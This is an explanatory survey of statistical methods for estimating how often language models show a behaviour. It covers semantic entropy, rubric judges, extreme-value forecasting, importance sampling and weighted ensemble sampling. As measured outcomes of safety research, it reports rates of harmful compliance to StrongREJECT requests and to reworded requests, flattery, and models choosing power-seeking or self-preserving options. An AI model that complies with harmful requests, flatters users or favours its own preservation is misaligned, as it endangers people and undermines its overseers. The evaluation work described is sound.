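Changing the scenario is different from rewording the question. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used the same six forms with 22 mostly newer models and drew 60 responses per scenario. They then changed morally relevant details, for example by replacing anonymous hostages with the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made the rule-breaking action 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Because a model may have good reason to answer the changed question differently, the action likelihood should be reported separately for each version of the scenario instead of averaged as if the versions were alternative phrasings.

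### Sorting open-ended answers by meaning

In a moral survey, the researcher writes the two actions in advance. For an open question, the researcher may not know what answers to expect, so the groups have to come from the responses. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) presents a way to form these groups and a measure of how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, called semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to find questions on which a model makes up arbitrary answers, since these tend to change from one sample to the next.

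The method has five steps:

1. Sample several responses to the same question, usually ten.
2. Test whether pairs of responses entail each other. Two responses mean the same if each follows from the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgment.
3. Form clusters. Compare each new response with the first member of each existing cluster, and start a new cluster if it matches none of them.
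4. Add up the probability in each cluster, or count its members.
5. Compute the entropy of the clusters, H = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where c runs over the clusters.

The question matters in the second step because "Paris" by itself isn't a claim. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

Suppose a user says he thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the model to confirm. We sample ten responses, all worded differently. Six give Canberra as the capital, three give Sydney and one gives Melbourne. Counting responses by meaning gives Canberra an estimated probability of 0.6. This estimate is imprecise with only ten samples. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. If 60 of 100 responses gave Canberra, the interval would run from 0.50 to 0.69.

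The entropy over meanings is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90. If we treat all ten strings as different answers, the entropy is log 10 = 2.30. This may be far below the model's true entropy over strings, because an estimate from ten samples cannot exceed log 10, however many wordings the model could have used.

The published formulas for the last step differ. Kuhn and colleagues average −log P(c) over the clusters with equal weight, which would give 1.34 in this example. Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, which gives the correct 0.90.

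Semantic entropy is useful for its original purpose. Across 30 combinations of models and tests, Farquhar and colleagues found that it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over strings. This is good evidence that grouping by meaning removes irrelevant variation.

### Entropy measures spread

But entropy doesn't measure how likely a particular behavior is. In the Australian example, we might want to know how likely the model is to agree with the user's mistake, which has an estimated probability of 0.3. If six responses had said Sydney and three Canberra, that estimate would have been 0.6, but the entropy would still have been 0.90. The entropy would have been zero whether all ten responses had said Sydney or all ten had said Canberra.

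Farquhar also said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. These may be common. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets the model was wrong on nearly half the questions where every sample had the same meaning.

Ma and colleagues propose separating these cases with raw logits instead of probabilities. On questions where all the samples agreed, their score ranked right and wrong answers correctly 59% to 67% of the time, while semantic entropy can do no better than chance. However, this score isn't a disposition either, because adding 5 to every logit changes the score but doesn't change the probabilities, and therefore doesn't change the model's behavior.

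To measure a disposition, we need the probability of the relevant cluster and can skip the final entropy calculation. Kuhn and colleagues call the total probability of every way to state a correct answer intractable, and estimate entropy because they can write it as an average over samples. This seems too pessimistic, because P(S) can also be written that way, as the average of a score that is 1 if a response belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The fraction of sampled responses in S is an unbiased estimate of P(S) for any number of samples, provided that we choose the behavior in advance. If we choose the largest cluster after seeing the samples, the estimate of its probability will tend to be too high.

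### Counting responses or weighting them

Researchers can estimate a cluster's probability by counting its sampled responses, or by adding up the sequence probabilities of those responses and dividing by the total for all clusters. The second method uses more information, but it can bring back the problem of unlikely wordings.

Suppose a behavior has a probability of 0.6, divided evenly among 600 wordings of ten tokens each. The only other response is a two-token refusal with a probability of 0.4. A typical set of ten samples contains six different wordings of the behavior and four copies of the refusal. These are the estimates of P(S) from each method:

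| Method | From these ten samples | With unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| Count the responses | 60% | 60% |
| Weight by exact probability, keep copies | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Weight by exact probability, drop copies | 1.5% | 60% |
| Weight by length-normalized probability, keep copies | 54% | 54% |
| Weight by length-normalized probability, drop copies | 83% | 99.8% |

If we keep duplicate samples, weighting by exact probability counts each string's probability twice, because a more probable string appears more often in the sample and each copy also gets a larger weight. Dropping duplicates solves this only after we have sampled nearly all of the wordings. With ten samples, the six observed wordings of the behavior have a total probability of just 0.006.

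Length normalization causes a different error. Farquhar and colleagues replace each sequence probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then divide by the total so that the clusters add up to 1, but this division doesn't restore the right proportions. A ten-token wording with a probability of 0.001 has a geometric mean of 0.50, and the two-token refusal has 0.63, so the refusal counts as only slightly more likely than that wording, although it is 400 times as likely. The 54% in the table is close to the truth only because these two geometric means happen to be similar.

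Farquhar and colleagues also tested a variant that counts responses, and it detected errors about as well as their main method. The choice therefore matters little for ranking questions by uncertainty, but much more for estimating a disposition, where counting is the safer default. Counts also automatically reflect the sampling settings that produced the responses. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best for predicting errors, but users may have a different setting.

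Exact probabilities have an advantage over sampling when a few short strings account for most of the behavior. In one of Kuhn and colleagues' illustrations, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4. From these two strings alone, we know without any sampling error that the model names Paris at least 90% of the time.

### Lists of acceptable answers

Some tests use a list written before any responses are sampled. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, lists true and false reference answers for each question. One of its scores is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total probability of all the listed answers.

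The total for the true answers is a lower bound on how often the model answers truthfully, but the ratio isn't. Suppose the listed true answers have a total probability of 0.0002 and the false ones have 0.0001. The ratio is 0.67, although the model would almost always write something that isn't on the list. If the test's author adds more wordings of the same false answer, with a total probability of 0.0003, the ratio falls to 0.33 even though the model hasn't changed.

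A reference list works better as a guide for grading sampled responses than as a complete set of strings, but the result still depends on how strictly the grader compares responses with the references. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference was above 0.3. When they required an exact match, measured accuracy fell from 50.6% to 39.4% on TriviaQA, and from 82.4% to 64.6% on CoQA, a test in which models answer questions about a passage. The looser rule matched human grading of 200 answers in 96% of cases on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA, so most of the drop probably came from rejecting correct answers that were worded differently.

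Farquhar and colleagues found that the word overlap between a longer response and a short reference answer is always too low to be useful, so they asked GPT-4 whether the response meant the same as any of the reference answers. With this method, the reference answers don't have to include every wording, but they still have to include every acceptable answer.

### Meanings that have not appeared yet

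A sample can also miss some meanings entirely. Statisticians have studied this since the 1940s, when ecologists wanted to know how many species their collections had missed. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, discuss several solutions, including a classical one called the Good–Turing estimator. It estimates the total probability of everything unseen as

(number of categories seen exactly once) / M.

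In the Australian example, Melbourne was the only answer that appeared exactly once, so there is roughly a 10% chance that the next response gives a fourth answer. All ten wordings appeared exactly once, so the same formula gives a 100% chance that the next response has a new wording. The sample covers most of the meanings but almost none of the wordings, so researchers can count meanings even when they have no hope of listing every wording.

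Ma and Yang propose a more elaborate method. They find the distribution of category probabilities that best explains how many categories appeared once, twice and so on, and use it to estimate the entropy or the number of unseen categories. They note that simpler estimates based on observed frequencies can be severely biased because they assign no probability to anything unseen.

By design, these methods don't use information about what the categories are. They might show that 10% of a model's responses would have meanings we haven't seen, but not whether any of those responses would be harmful.

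### What counts as the same answer?

All of these estimates depend on deciding which responses have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues' entailment model agreed with human judgments in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA, based on 300 judgments for each. In a smaller check at temperature 1.5, its accuracy fell to 61%. Many responses at that temperature were nonsensical combinations of words, so it was hard to say what they meant.

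Two-way entailment can also be too strict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered 1998 in some responses and 1 October 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as made up. The difference could matter to a historian, but probably not to someone who only asked for the year.

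Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that entailment is the wrong test. What matters is whether two responses give the same answer to the question, and they think that errors in this comparison limit current methods more than the choice of formula for combining the comparisons. They measured the average similarity that existing tools assigned to 1,000 pairs of each kind:

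| Tool | Pairs of responses | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Same answer, very different lengths | 0.29 |
| General-purpose sentence encoder | Contradictory answers, otherwise the same wording | 0.91 |
| Language model's internal representations | Contradictory answers with the same ending | 0.87 |

The first result doesn't necessarily contradict the 92.7% accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues reported, because Hoche and colleagues chose pairs they expected to be difficult, and an average similarity isn't an accuracy. The TriviaQA responses also followed ten worked examples with short answers, which probably made them much more uniform. The entailment model may well work for short answers in a consistent format and fail when one response is a few words and another is a full sentence.

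The results for encoders are a serious problem for methods that use graded similarity instead of clusters. These methods put the similarity of every pair of responses in a table and compute an entropy from the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarize its structure. For two responses with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2 when scaled to add up to 1. The entropy is 0 for identical responses and 0.69 for completely different ones, but only 0.18 for a contradictory pair with a similarity of 0.91.

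Graded similarity can help measure spread because it avoids a sharp cutoff between same and different. It doesn't give P(S), though, because it doesn't define a set of responses to count. We could average each response's similarity to a target answer, but with this encoder the average could be 0.91 even if the model always contradicts that answer.

Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder to place two correct responses to the same question close together, and a correct and an incorrect response far apart. Replacing the standard tools with this encoder improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons. This supports their argument only indirectly, because better error detection doesn't prove that the responses are grouped correctly. Their training also assumes that all correct responses give the same answer, which is false for a request such as "Name a river in France."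 And the training pairs never consist of two incorrect responses, although researchers who study misconceptions or flattery need to know which wrong answers belong in the same group.

### Clusters that depend on the order

Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule to check biographies that GPT-4 had written. They broke each biography into separate claims, wrote questions about each claim, and sampled new answers. Two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would count as the same answer.

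However, it would also match "1998" with "5 March 1998", which contradicts the October date. Similarity under this rule is intransitive, so one response can match two others that don't match each other. If we compare each new response only with the first member of each cluster, the result depends on the order of the responses. If the October date comes first, "1998" joins its cluster and the March date gets its own, so the October date's cluster has a probability of 2/3. If the March date comes first, "1998" joins the March cluster instead, and the October date's cluster has a probability of 1/3. If "1998" comes first, all three end up in one cluster with a probability of 1.

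Two-way entailment should be transitive in theory, but Kuhn and colleagues note that errors by the entailment model can break this transitivity. They noticed no problem in practice with their short answers.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which aims to make model responses more varied, removes the dependence on order. A language model judges every pair of responses by criteria written for the task, and any responses connected by a chain of matches form one cluster. But chaining makes a single false match more damaging, because it can merge two whole clusters. If one cluster has six responses and another has three, there are 18 pairs between them. If each pair has a 2% chance of a false match and errors are independent, the two clusters have about a 30% chance of merging. Collecting more samples would make the estimate worse, since clusters of 60 and 30 responses have 1,800 pairs between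 them and would almost certainly merge.

### Behaviors defined by a rubric

For most dispositions, we can write a rubric that defines the behavior and have a judge apply it to each response separately, without comparing responses with each other. This is better because a behavior such as agreeing with a user's mistake covers responses with many different meanings. Ten responses then need ten judgments instead of up to 45 comparisons, and the order of the responses doesn't affect the result. Sauter and Schirmer similarly assign free-text responses to one of two actions, first by fixed rules and then with a language model for responses the rules can't place.

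The rubric has to specify how to classify difficult cases, such as a response that agrees with the user in its first sentence and corrects him in the second. Whether this counts as agreement is partly a decision about what to measure, so two researchers could get different values of P(S) from the same responses without either making an error.

The judge will also make mistakes. If it recognizes a fraction h of the responses that show the behavior, and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, the measured rate is

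P(S) × h + (1 − P(S)) × f.

Suppose h is 0.9 and f is 0.05. A true rate of 30% gives a measured rate of 30.5%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A true rate of 5% gives 9.3%, and at very low rates false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If we know h and f, we can correct the measured rate by subtracting f and dividing the result by h − f.

This correction assumes that h stays the same, but a judge may recognize familiar phrases more easily than unusual ones. Suppose it catches 95% of refusals that use a stock phrase and 60% of the rest, with no false alarms. A model refuses 40% of requests both before and after some training, but the share of its refusals that use the stock phrase drops from 90% to 10%. The measured refusal rate falls from 37% to 25%, although the model refuses as often as before. To catch this error, researchers need to check the judge against human labels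 on responses from both versions of the model.

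## How can a behavior too rare for ordinary sampling be measured?

Counting judged responses works well for common behaviors but fails for rare ones. If a model shows a behavior once in 10,000 responses, 500 samples contain 0.05 cases on average. About 95% of the time they contain none, so the estimated rate is zero. The rest of the time they usually contain one, so the estimate is 1/500, which is 20 times too high. Reducing the typical error to 10% of the true rate would take about a million samples for a single prompt.

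Even rare behaviors matter because people use language models so much. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behavior that occurs once in a million responses would appear about 2,500 times a day.

Rarity is the strongest practical reason to score a target string instead, since one pass through the model gives the string's probability however unlikely it is. But that probability can be low because of the wording alone, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the behavior itself with a practical amount of compute.

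### Forecasting from one sentence

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict from a small test what a model would do after release. They call the probability that a given query produces the behavior its "elicitation probability". Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably miss them. They therefore measure how the highest values in the test grow as queries are added, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

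They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. They estimated the elicitation probability of a query in three ways:

- the probability of one fixed sentence that contains harmful instructions
- the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the query and the words before it
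- the fraction of sampled responses that contain this word anywhere

Jones and colleagues used the fixed sentence and the single word for most of their experiments because scoring them takes little compute, though they note that the fixed sentence misses the same instructions in a different word order. The word's probability is higher, but it represents a realistic risk only if a user can supply the beginning of the model's reply. Sampling replies and checking them for the word comes closest to measuring the behavior's probability, though this would also count a safety warning that mentions the word.

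Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line between −log(−log Q(n)) and log n, using the ten highest values in the test. Along this line, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 is above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying it by 0.75 again gives 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 0.00003, for the top query in 10,000. One more step gives about 0.0004 for the top query in 100,000.

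Jones and colleagues compared these forecasts with the actual values in larger sets of queries. They also tried a simpler method that fits one curve to all the test values instead of only the highest. An error of 1 in this table means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Measured by | Average error | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any query | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Single word | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
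| Chance of at least one case (test of 1,000 queries) | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of any query | Sampled responses | 0.17 | Not compared here |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

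The last row is the most relevant to behavior because it doesn't depend on one sentence. For this experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where the behavior was especially rare, for a total of at least a million responses per substance. The error is probably smaller partly because the highest probabilities were much larger, so forecasts had less room to be off by a factor of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

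An accurate forecast for a sentence doesn't easily convert into one for the behavior. In the example above, suppose the behavior is always 1,000 times as likely as the sentence. Multiplying the sentence's forecast by 1,000 gives a behavior probability of 0.42 for the top query in 100,000. But applying the extrapolation directly to the behavior gives exponents of 5 and 3 in the test, a factor of 0.6, and a forecast of 0.08. The straight line can hold exactly for the sentence or for the behavior, but not for both, even when the wording share is the same for every query.

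Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 0.05 on the ordinary probability scale. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers caution that the answers might not reflect how the model responds to open-ended prompts. In all their forecasts, they also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test.

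### Reweighting samples from another model

Importance sampling measures the behavior more directly, and Jones and colleagues suggested it as a way to reduce the computation needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) develops it into a full method, which samples from a second model that shows the behavior more often and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

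Let p(s) be the probability of a response in the original model and q(s) its probability in the second model. Let h(s) be 1 if a judge decides that the response shows the behavior, and 0 otherwise. Then

P(S) = Σ p(s) × h(s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × h(s), where both sums run over all responses.

The sum on the right is an average over responses from the second model. We can therefore draw k responses from that model and estimate P(S) as

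(1/k) × Σ h(s) × p(s) / q(s), where the sum runs over the k sampled responses.

Each response s has weight p(s) / q(s), so a response that is a thousand times as likely in the second model as in the first counts as one thousandth of a case.

Suppose we draw 500 responses, the judge finds 200 of them harmful, and the mean weight of those 200 is 0.00025. The estimated rate of harmful responses is 200 × 0.00025 / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling of 500 responses would probably have found no harmful ones.

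String probabilities are more useful here, where we use them to compute weights. We score each sampled response under both models by teacher forcing, then divide its probability under the original model by its probability under the second. If a long response has a log-probability of −120.0 in the original model and −111.7 in the second, its weight is e⁻⁸·³, or about 0.00025. Each exact wording is extremely unlikely under both models, but most of that improbability cancels in the ratio. We don't have to choose a target string, because the judge defines the behavior and the wordings are sampled from the second model.

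The ideal second model would show the behavior every time and produce each response with probability equal to its wording share, p(s|S). Every weight would then be p(s) / p(s|S) = P(S), so a single sample would give the exact behavior probability. Nobody can build this model without already knowing that probability, so researchers approximate the model.

Angell and colleagues make their second model by adjusting the original model's internal activations while it runs, which requires no training. They then bring it closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and, after a set number of tokens, letting the original model finish the response. Tokens written after the handover have the same probability under both models, so they don't affect the weight. Angell and colleagues choose the strength of these adjustments on a subset of the queries to keep the estimates' variance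 as low as possible.

### Harmful responses hidden by greedy decoding

Angell and colleagues first showed why such a method is needed. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, without any tricks to get around the models' training. They compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1. These are the percentages of requests with at least one harmful response:

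| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B could reach 74.0% without usually complying, because a request with a behavior probability of just 0.0001 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. As in the unlearning tests, a harmless greedy response is weak evidence about rare harmful ones. The ranking of models can also change with more samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but this reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

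Importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. Angell and colleagues also tested flattery and made-up facts on 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

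Comparing importance-sampling estimates with ordinary sampling is least informative for the rarest behaviors. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary samples per query as the reference and left out queries for which no sample showed the behavior. If the true probability is 0.0001, this excludes about 37% of such queries, and the reference estimates for the rest are about 58% too high on average. Some of their importance-sampling estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by counting cases in ordinary samples.

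Because these estimates take less compute, the researchers could also test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B was 0.00000013 for the original wording and 0.28 for the most harmful rewrite. Fresh samples confirmed the general pattern in a subset of 100 requests, where 11% of the originals produced a harmful response within 100 samples, compared with 61% of the most harmful rewrites.

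So a precise estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to what users will encounter. Angell and colleagues address this by estimating the behavior probability for many queries, as Jones and colleagues do, but by importance sampling instead of from a fixed sentence. If F is the fraction of queries with a behavior probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

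1 − Fⁿ.

If 99.9% of queries are below the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries reaches it. They estimated F from 30% of the rewrites and predicted the results for the other 70% well. This test is easier than it sounds, because they appear to have split the rewrites at random. Most queries in the 70% would be rewrites of requests that also appeared in the 30%.

### Wordings the second model does not produce

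The average of many importance-sampling estimates is correct if the second model can produce every response that shows the behavior. A single estimate can still be far off because a few responses may have very large weights.

Suppose the original model has two ways of showing a behavior, each with a probability of 0.00005, so P(S) is 0.0001. The second model uses the first way in 39.9% of its responses and the second way in only 0.1%. The weights are about 0.000125 for the first way and 0.05 for the second. In 61% of runs with 500 draws, the second way never appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. When it appears once, the estimate rises to about 0.00015.

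The runs that miss half of the behavior also look the most reliable, because they contain about 200 harmful responses with similar weights and nothing in the sample shows that anything is missing. If the second model uses the second way only once in a billion responses, practically every run gives the same wrong answer. Mixing in the original model gives every response a nonzero probability, but it doesn't make a rare wording likely to appear in 500 draws.

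Long responses make the problem worse because the log of the weight is a sum over tokens. If each token independently adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log of the weight has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 tokens and 10 after 10,000, where one standard deviation changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000. Switching to the original model early in the response limits this variation, but helps only if the opening is enough to bring about the behavior. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and left reasoning models and longer conversations to future work.

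Xun and colleagues built their benchmark, PosteriorBench, to measure how well second models cover a behavior. They drew a billion responses of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, and labeled them with exact text rules, such as whether a response contains a swear word or a Chinese character. This gave them 21 tasks with behavior probabilities from about 0.00001 to 0.1, along with real examples of each behavior. They measured coverage as

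D = the average of log [p(s|S) / q(s|S)] over real examples from the original model,

where q(s|S) is the response's share of the behavior in the second model. If the shares are the same in both models, D is zero. By a standard result in statistics, importance sampling needs roughly e to the power of D examples of the behavior for a reliable estimate.

In one task, the model is asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the target behavior is a swear word, which appears in about 0.0056% of responses. A system prompt chosen to encourage swearing gave a D of 25.1, which would require tens of billions of examples. Adjusting the activations, as Angell and colleagues do, gave 50.0, the benchmark's maximum, and the sample response was mostly gibberish containing a swear word.

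Training the second model on real examples reduced D to 3.1, but this took 3.7 million passes through the model, most of them to find the examples. A sample of 3.7 million ordinary responses would have contained about 200 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7%. None of the methods that Xun and colleagues tested was faithful and also needed little compute.

These results don't refute Angell and colleagues, whose estimates mostly agreed with ordinary sampling. Models that refuse harmful requests may have an easily adjusted internal signal for refusing, but there is less reason to expect one for swearing while explaining an idiom. Xun and colleagues found that how well adjusting activations worked depended more on which behavior was being measured than on how rare it was. They also confirmed that blending a second model with the original improved coverage for every method they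 tried it on, and that better coverage gave more accurate estimates of P(S).

A method that works for compliance with harmful requests may not work for other behaviors. Xun and colleagues also tried two behaviors that need a language model to judge them, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a physical body. Both were more common than many of the benchmark's tasks, yet every method covered them less well, partly because the responses were longer, which raises D.

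### Sampling only from the original model

Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, which doesn't require a second model. The method starts many responses from the original model and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it sorts the unfinished responses into groups, then copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number. It adjusts the responses' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same.

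Suppose we pause 100 unfinished responses, each with a weight of 0.01. Two seem to be heading towards a harmful answer and 98 do not. We replace them with 50 copies from each group. The 50 risky copies share a total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and the other 50 share 0.98. If five of the risky copies and none of the others end in harmful answers, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

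The estimate is correct on average however we sort the responses, though poor sorting makes it less precise. Early in a response, Liu and colleagues sort by the model's internal activations, because the opening text may not show how the response will continue. Later in the response, they sort by a classifier's score of how harmful the text is so far.

In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, a small story-writing model produced toxic text with a probability of about 0.0000124. The average estimate from one version of their method was within 1% of this, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. However, the estimates varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance. The 0.0000124 figure is also uncertain, because it corresponds to only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples. Liu and colleagues estimate that this version of their method is about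 twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

They also tested both methods on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples each:

| Type of request | Reference | Weighted ensemble | Method of Angell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0223 | 0.0179 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0319 | 0.0213 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0057 |

Weighted ensemble sampling was closer in all three cases, but two of these behaviors are not very rare. At a rate of 0.0259, 1,024 ordinary samples would contain about 27 cases and give an estimate with a typical error of about 19%, close to the 14% error of the weighted ensemble estimate. The second model in this comparison also seems to have been weak. Only 2.3% of its responses to the disinformation request were harmful, slightly fewer than in the original model, so the test may not show how well the method of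 Angell and colleagues can perform.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when researchers change the definition of the behavior after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted, which raised the true rate from 0.000044 to 0.00029. They then re-estimated the rate from the old samples. The version of weighted ensemble sampling that sorted only by the classifier's score was 14% off, while three versions that also used activations were off by about 2% or less. Reweighted samples from a second model gave an estimate 58% too low, because that model had been set up to produce the most toxic stories and rarely produced milder ones. Researchers who expect to revise their rubric could therefore avoid a lot of repeated sampling by using weighted ensemble sampling.

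### Extrapolating between two models

We can also use a second model without reweighting by blending its logits with the original model's in different proportions, measuring the behavior's rate in blends where it is common enough to sample, and extrapolating to the original model. Suppose the behavior appears in 40% of responses when the original model makes up a quarter of the blend, 4% when it makes up half, and 0.4% when it makes up three quarters. If the logarithm of the rate keeps falling in a straight line, the original model's rate is 0.04%.

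This avoids unstable weights, because every measured rate comes from an ordinary count. But it replaces a formula that is correct on average with an assumption about the shape of a curve. It can also fail when the two models word the behavior differently. Suppose the original model mostly shows the behavior in one style, with a probability of 0.0004, while the second model always uses another style, which has a probability of 0.00002 in the original. The rates measured in the blends may then reflect only the second style, and extending the line to the original model would give 0.00002 instead of the total, 0.00042.

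### When the behavior is a single token

Wu and Hilton, working at the Alignment Research Center, studied rare outputs in a setting where wording plays no part. They estimated how often the model's top choice after a random prompt is one particular token, the target token. The center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarizes the work.

They used very small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random prompt. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 passes through the model, so ordinary sampling would almost never find a case. Wu and Hilton compared two approaches:

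- Importance sampling draws prompts that make the target token more likely and reweights them.
- Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the target token.

One version of activation extrapolation splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand recorded activations then give a million artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

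Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. ARC remains interested in extrapolation because importance sampling requires finding at least one prompt that triggers the output. That may be impossible for some behaviors, even if we could still reason about how likely they are.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt and so gives an estimate of exactly zero. Their alternative searches the space of activations in stages. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the activations that passed the one before, the final probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Passing each stage is common enough to measure, but the result depends on a fitted model of what activations normally look like.

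They also object to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. With r for the true probability divided by the estimate, the score is

r − log r − 1.

Wu and Hilton's loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. They therefore used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, but nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates. Their method did best or nearly tied for best when the score penalized both kinds of error about equally. When it penalized underestimates much more, the older extrapolation method could score better because it tended to overestimate, which may be the better kind of error when checking for catastrophic behavior.

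We can't transfer these rankings directly to behaviors such as flattery or leaking secrets. ARC acknowledges that a developer worried about one particular token could block it, but a harmful plan can take many forms. The setting is useful for comparing estimators, but it leaves out the choice of wording and the judge.

### False alarms at low rates

Suppose the true rate of a behavior is 0.0001, and the judge catches every real case but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses. Among 10,000 responses, it flags one real case and about 50 harmless ones. About 98% of the flagged responses are false alarms, and the measured rate is 0.0051, or 51 times the true rate.

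Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the original model produces responses that the judge would flag. It can even let a single mistake dominate the estimate. In the earlier example with 500 draws, 200 responses were harmful and had a mean weight of 0.00025. The other 300 represent nearly everything the original model writes, so their weights average about 1.67. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, that adds about 1.67 / 500, or 0.0033, to an estimate that should be 0.0001.

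However, this also makes the worst mistakes easier to find. A researcher can read the flagged responses from highest weight to lowest. A response with a weight near 1 is about as likely in the original model as in the second one, so it is either a false alarm or an important real case. Checking a few of these by hand could correct most of the error.

False alarms could also affect the finding that Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 74.0% of requests. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, independently each time, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but don't report a false-positive rate.

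The results for Olmo 3 7B suggest that false alarms are rare. For 82% of the requests, the same judge found nothing harmful in any of the 10,000 responses, which would be very unlikely if it randomly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless responses. False alarms may still be more common for other models, whose refusals can be less clear. Checking flagged responses from each model would show whether they are.

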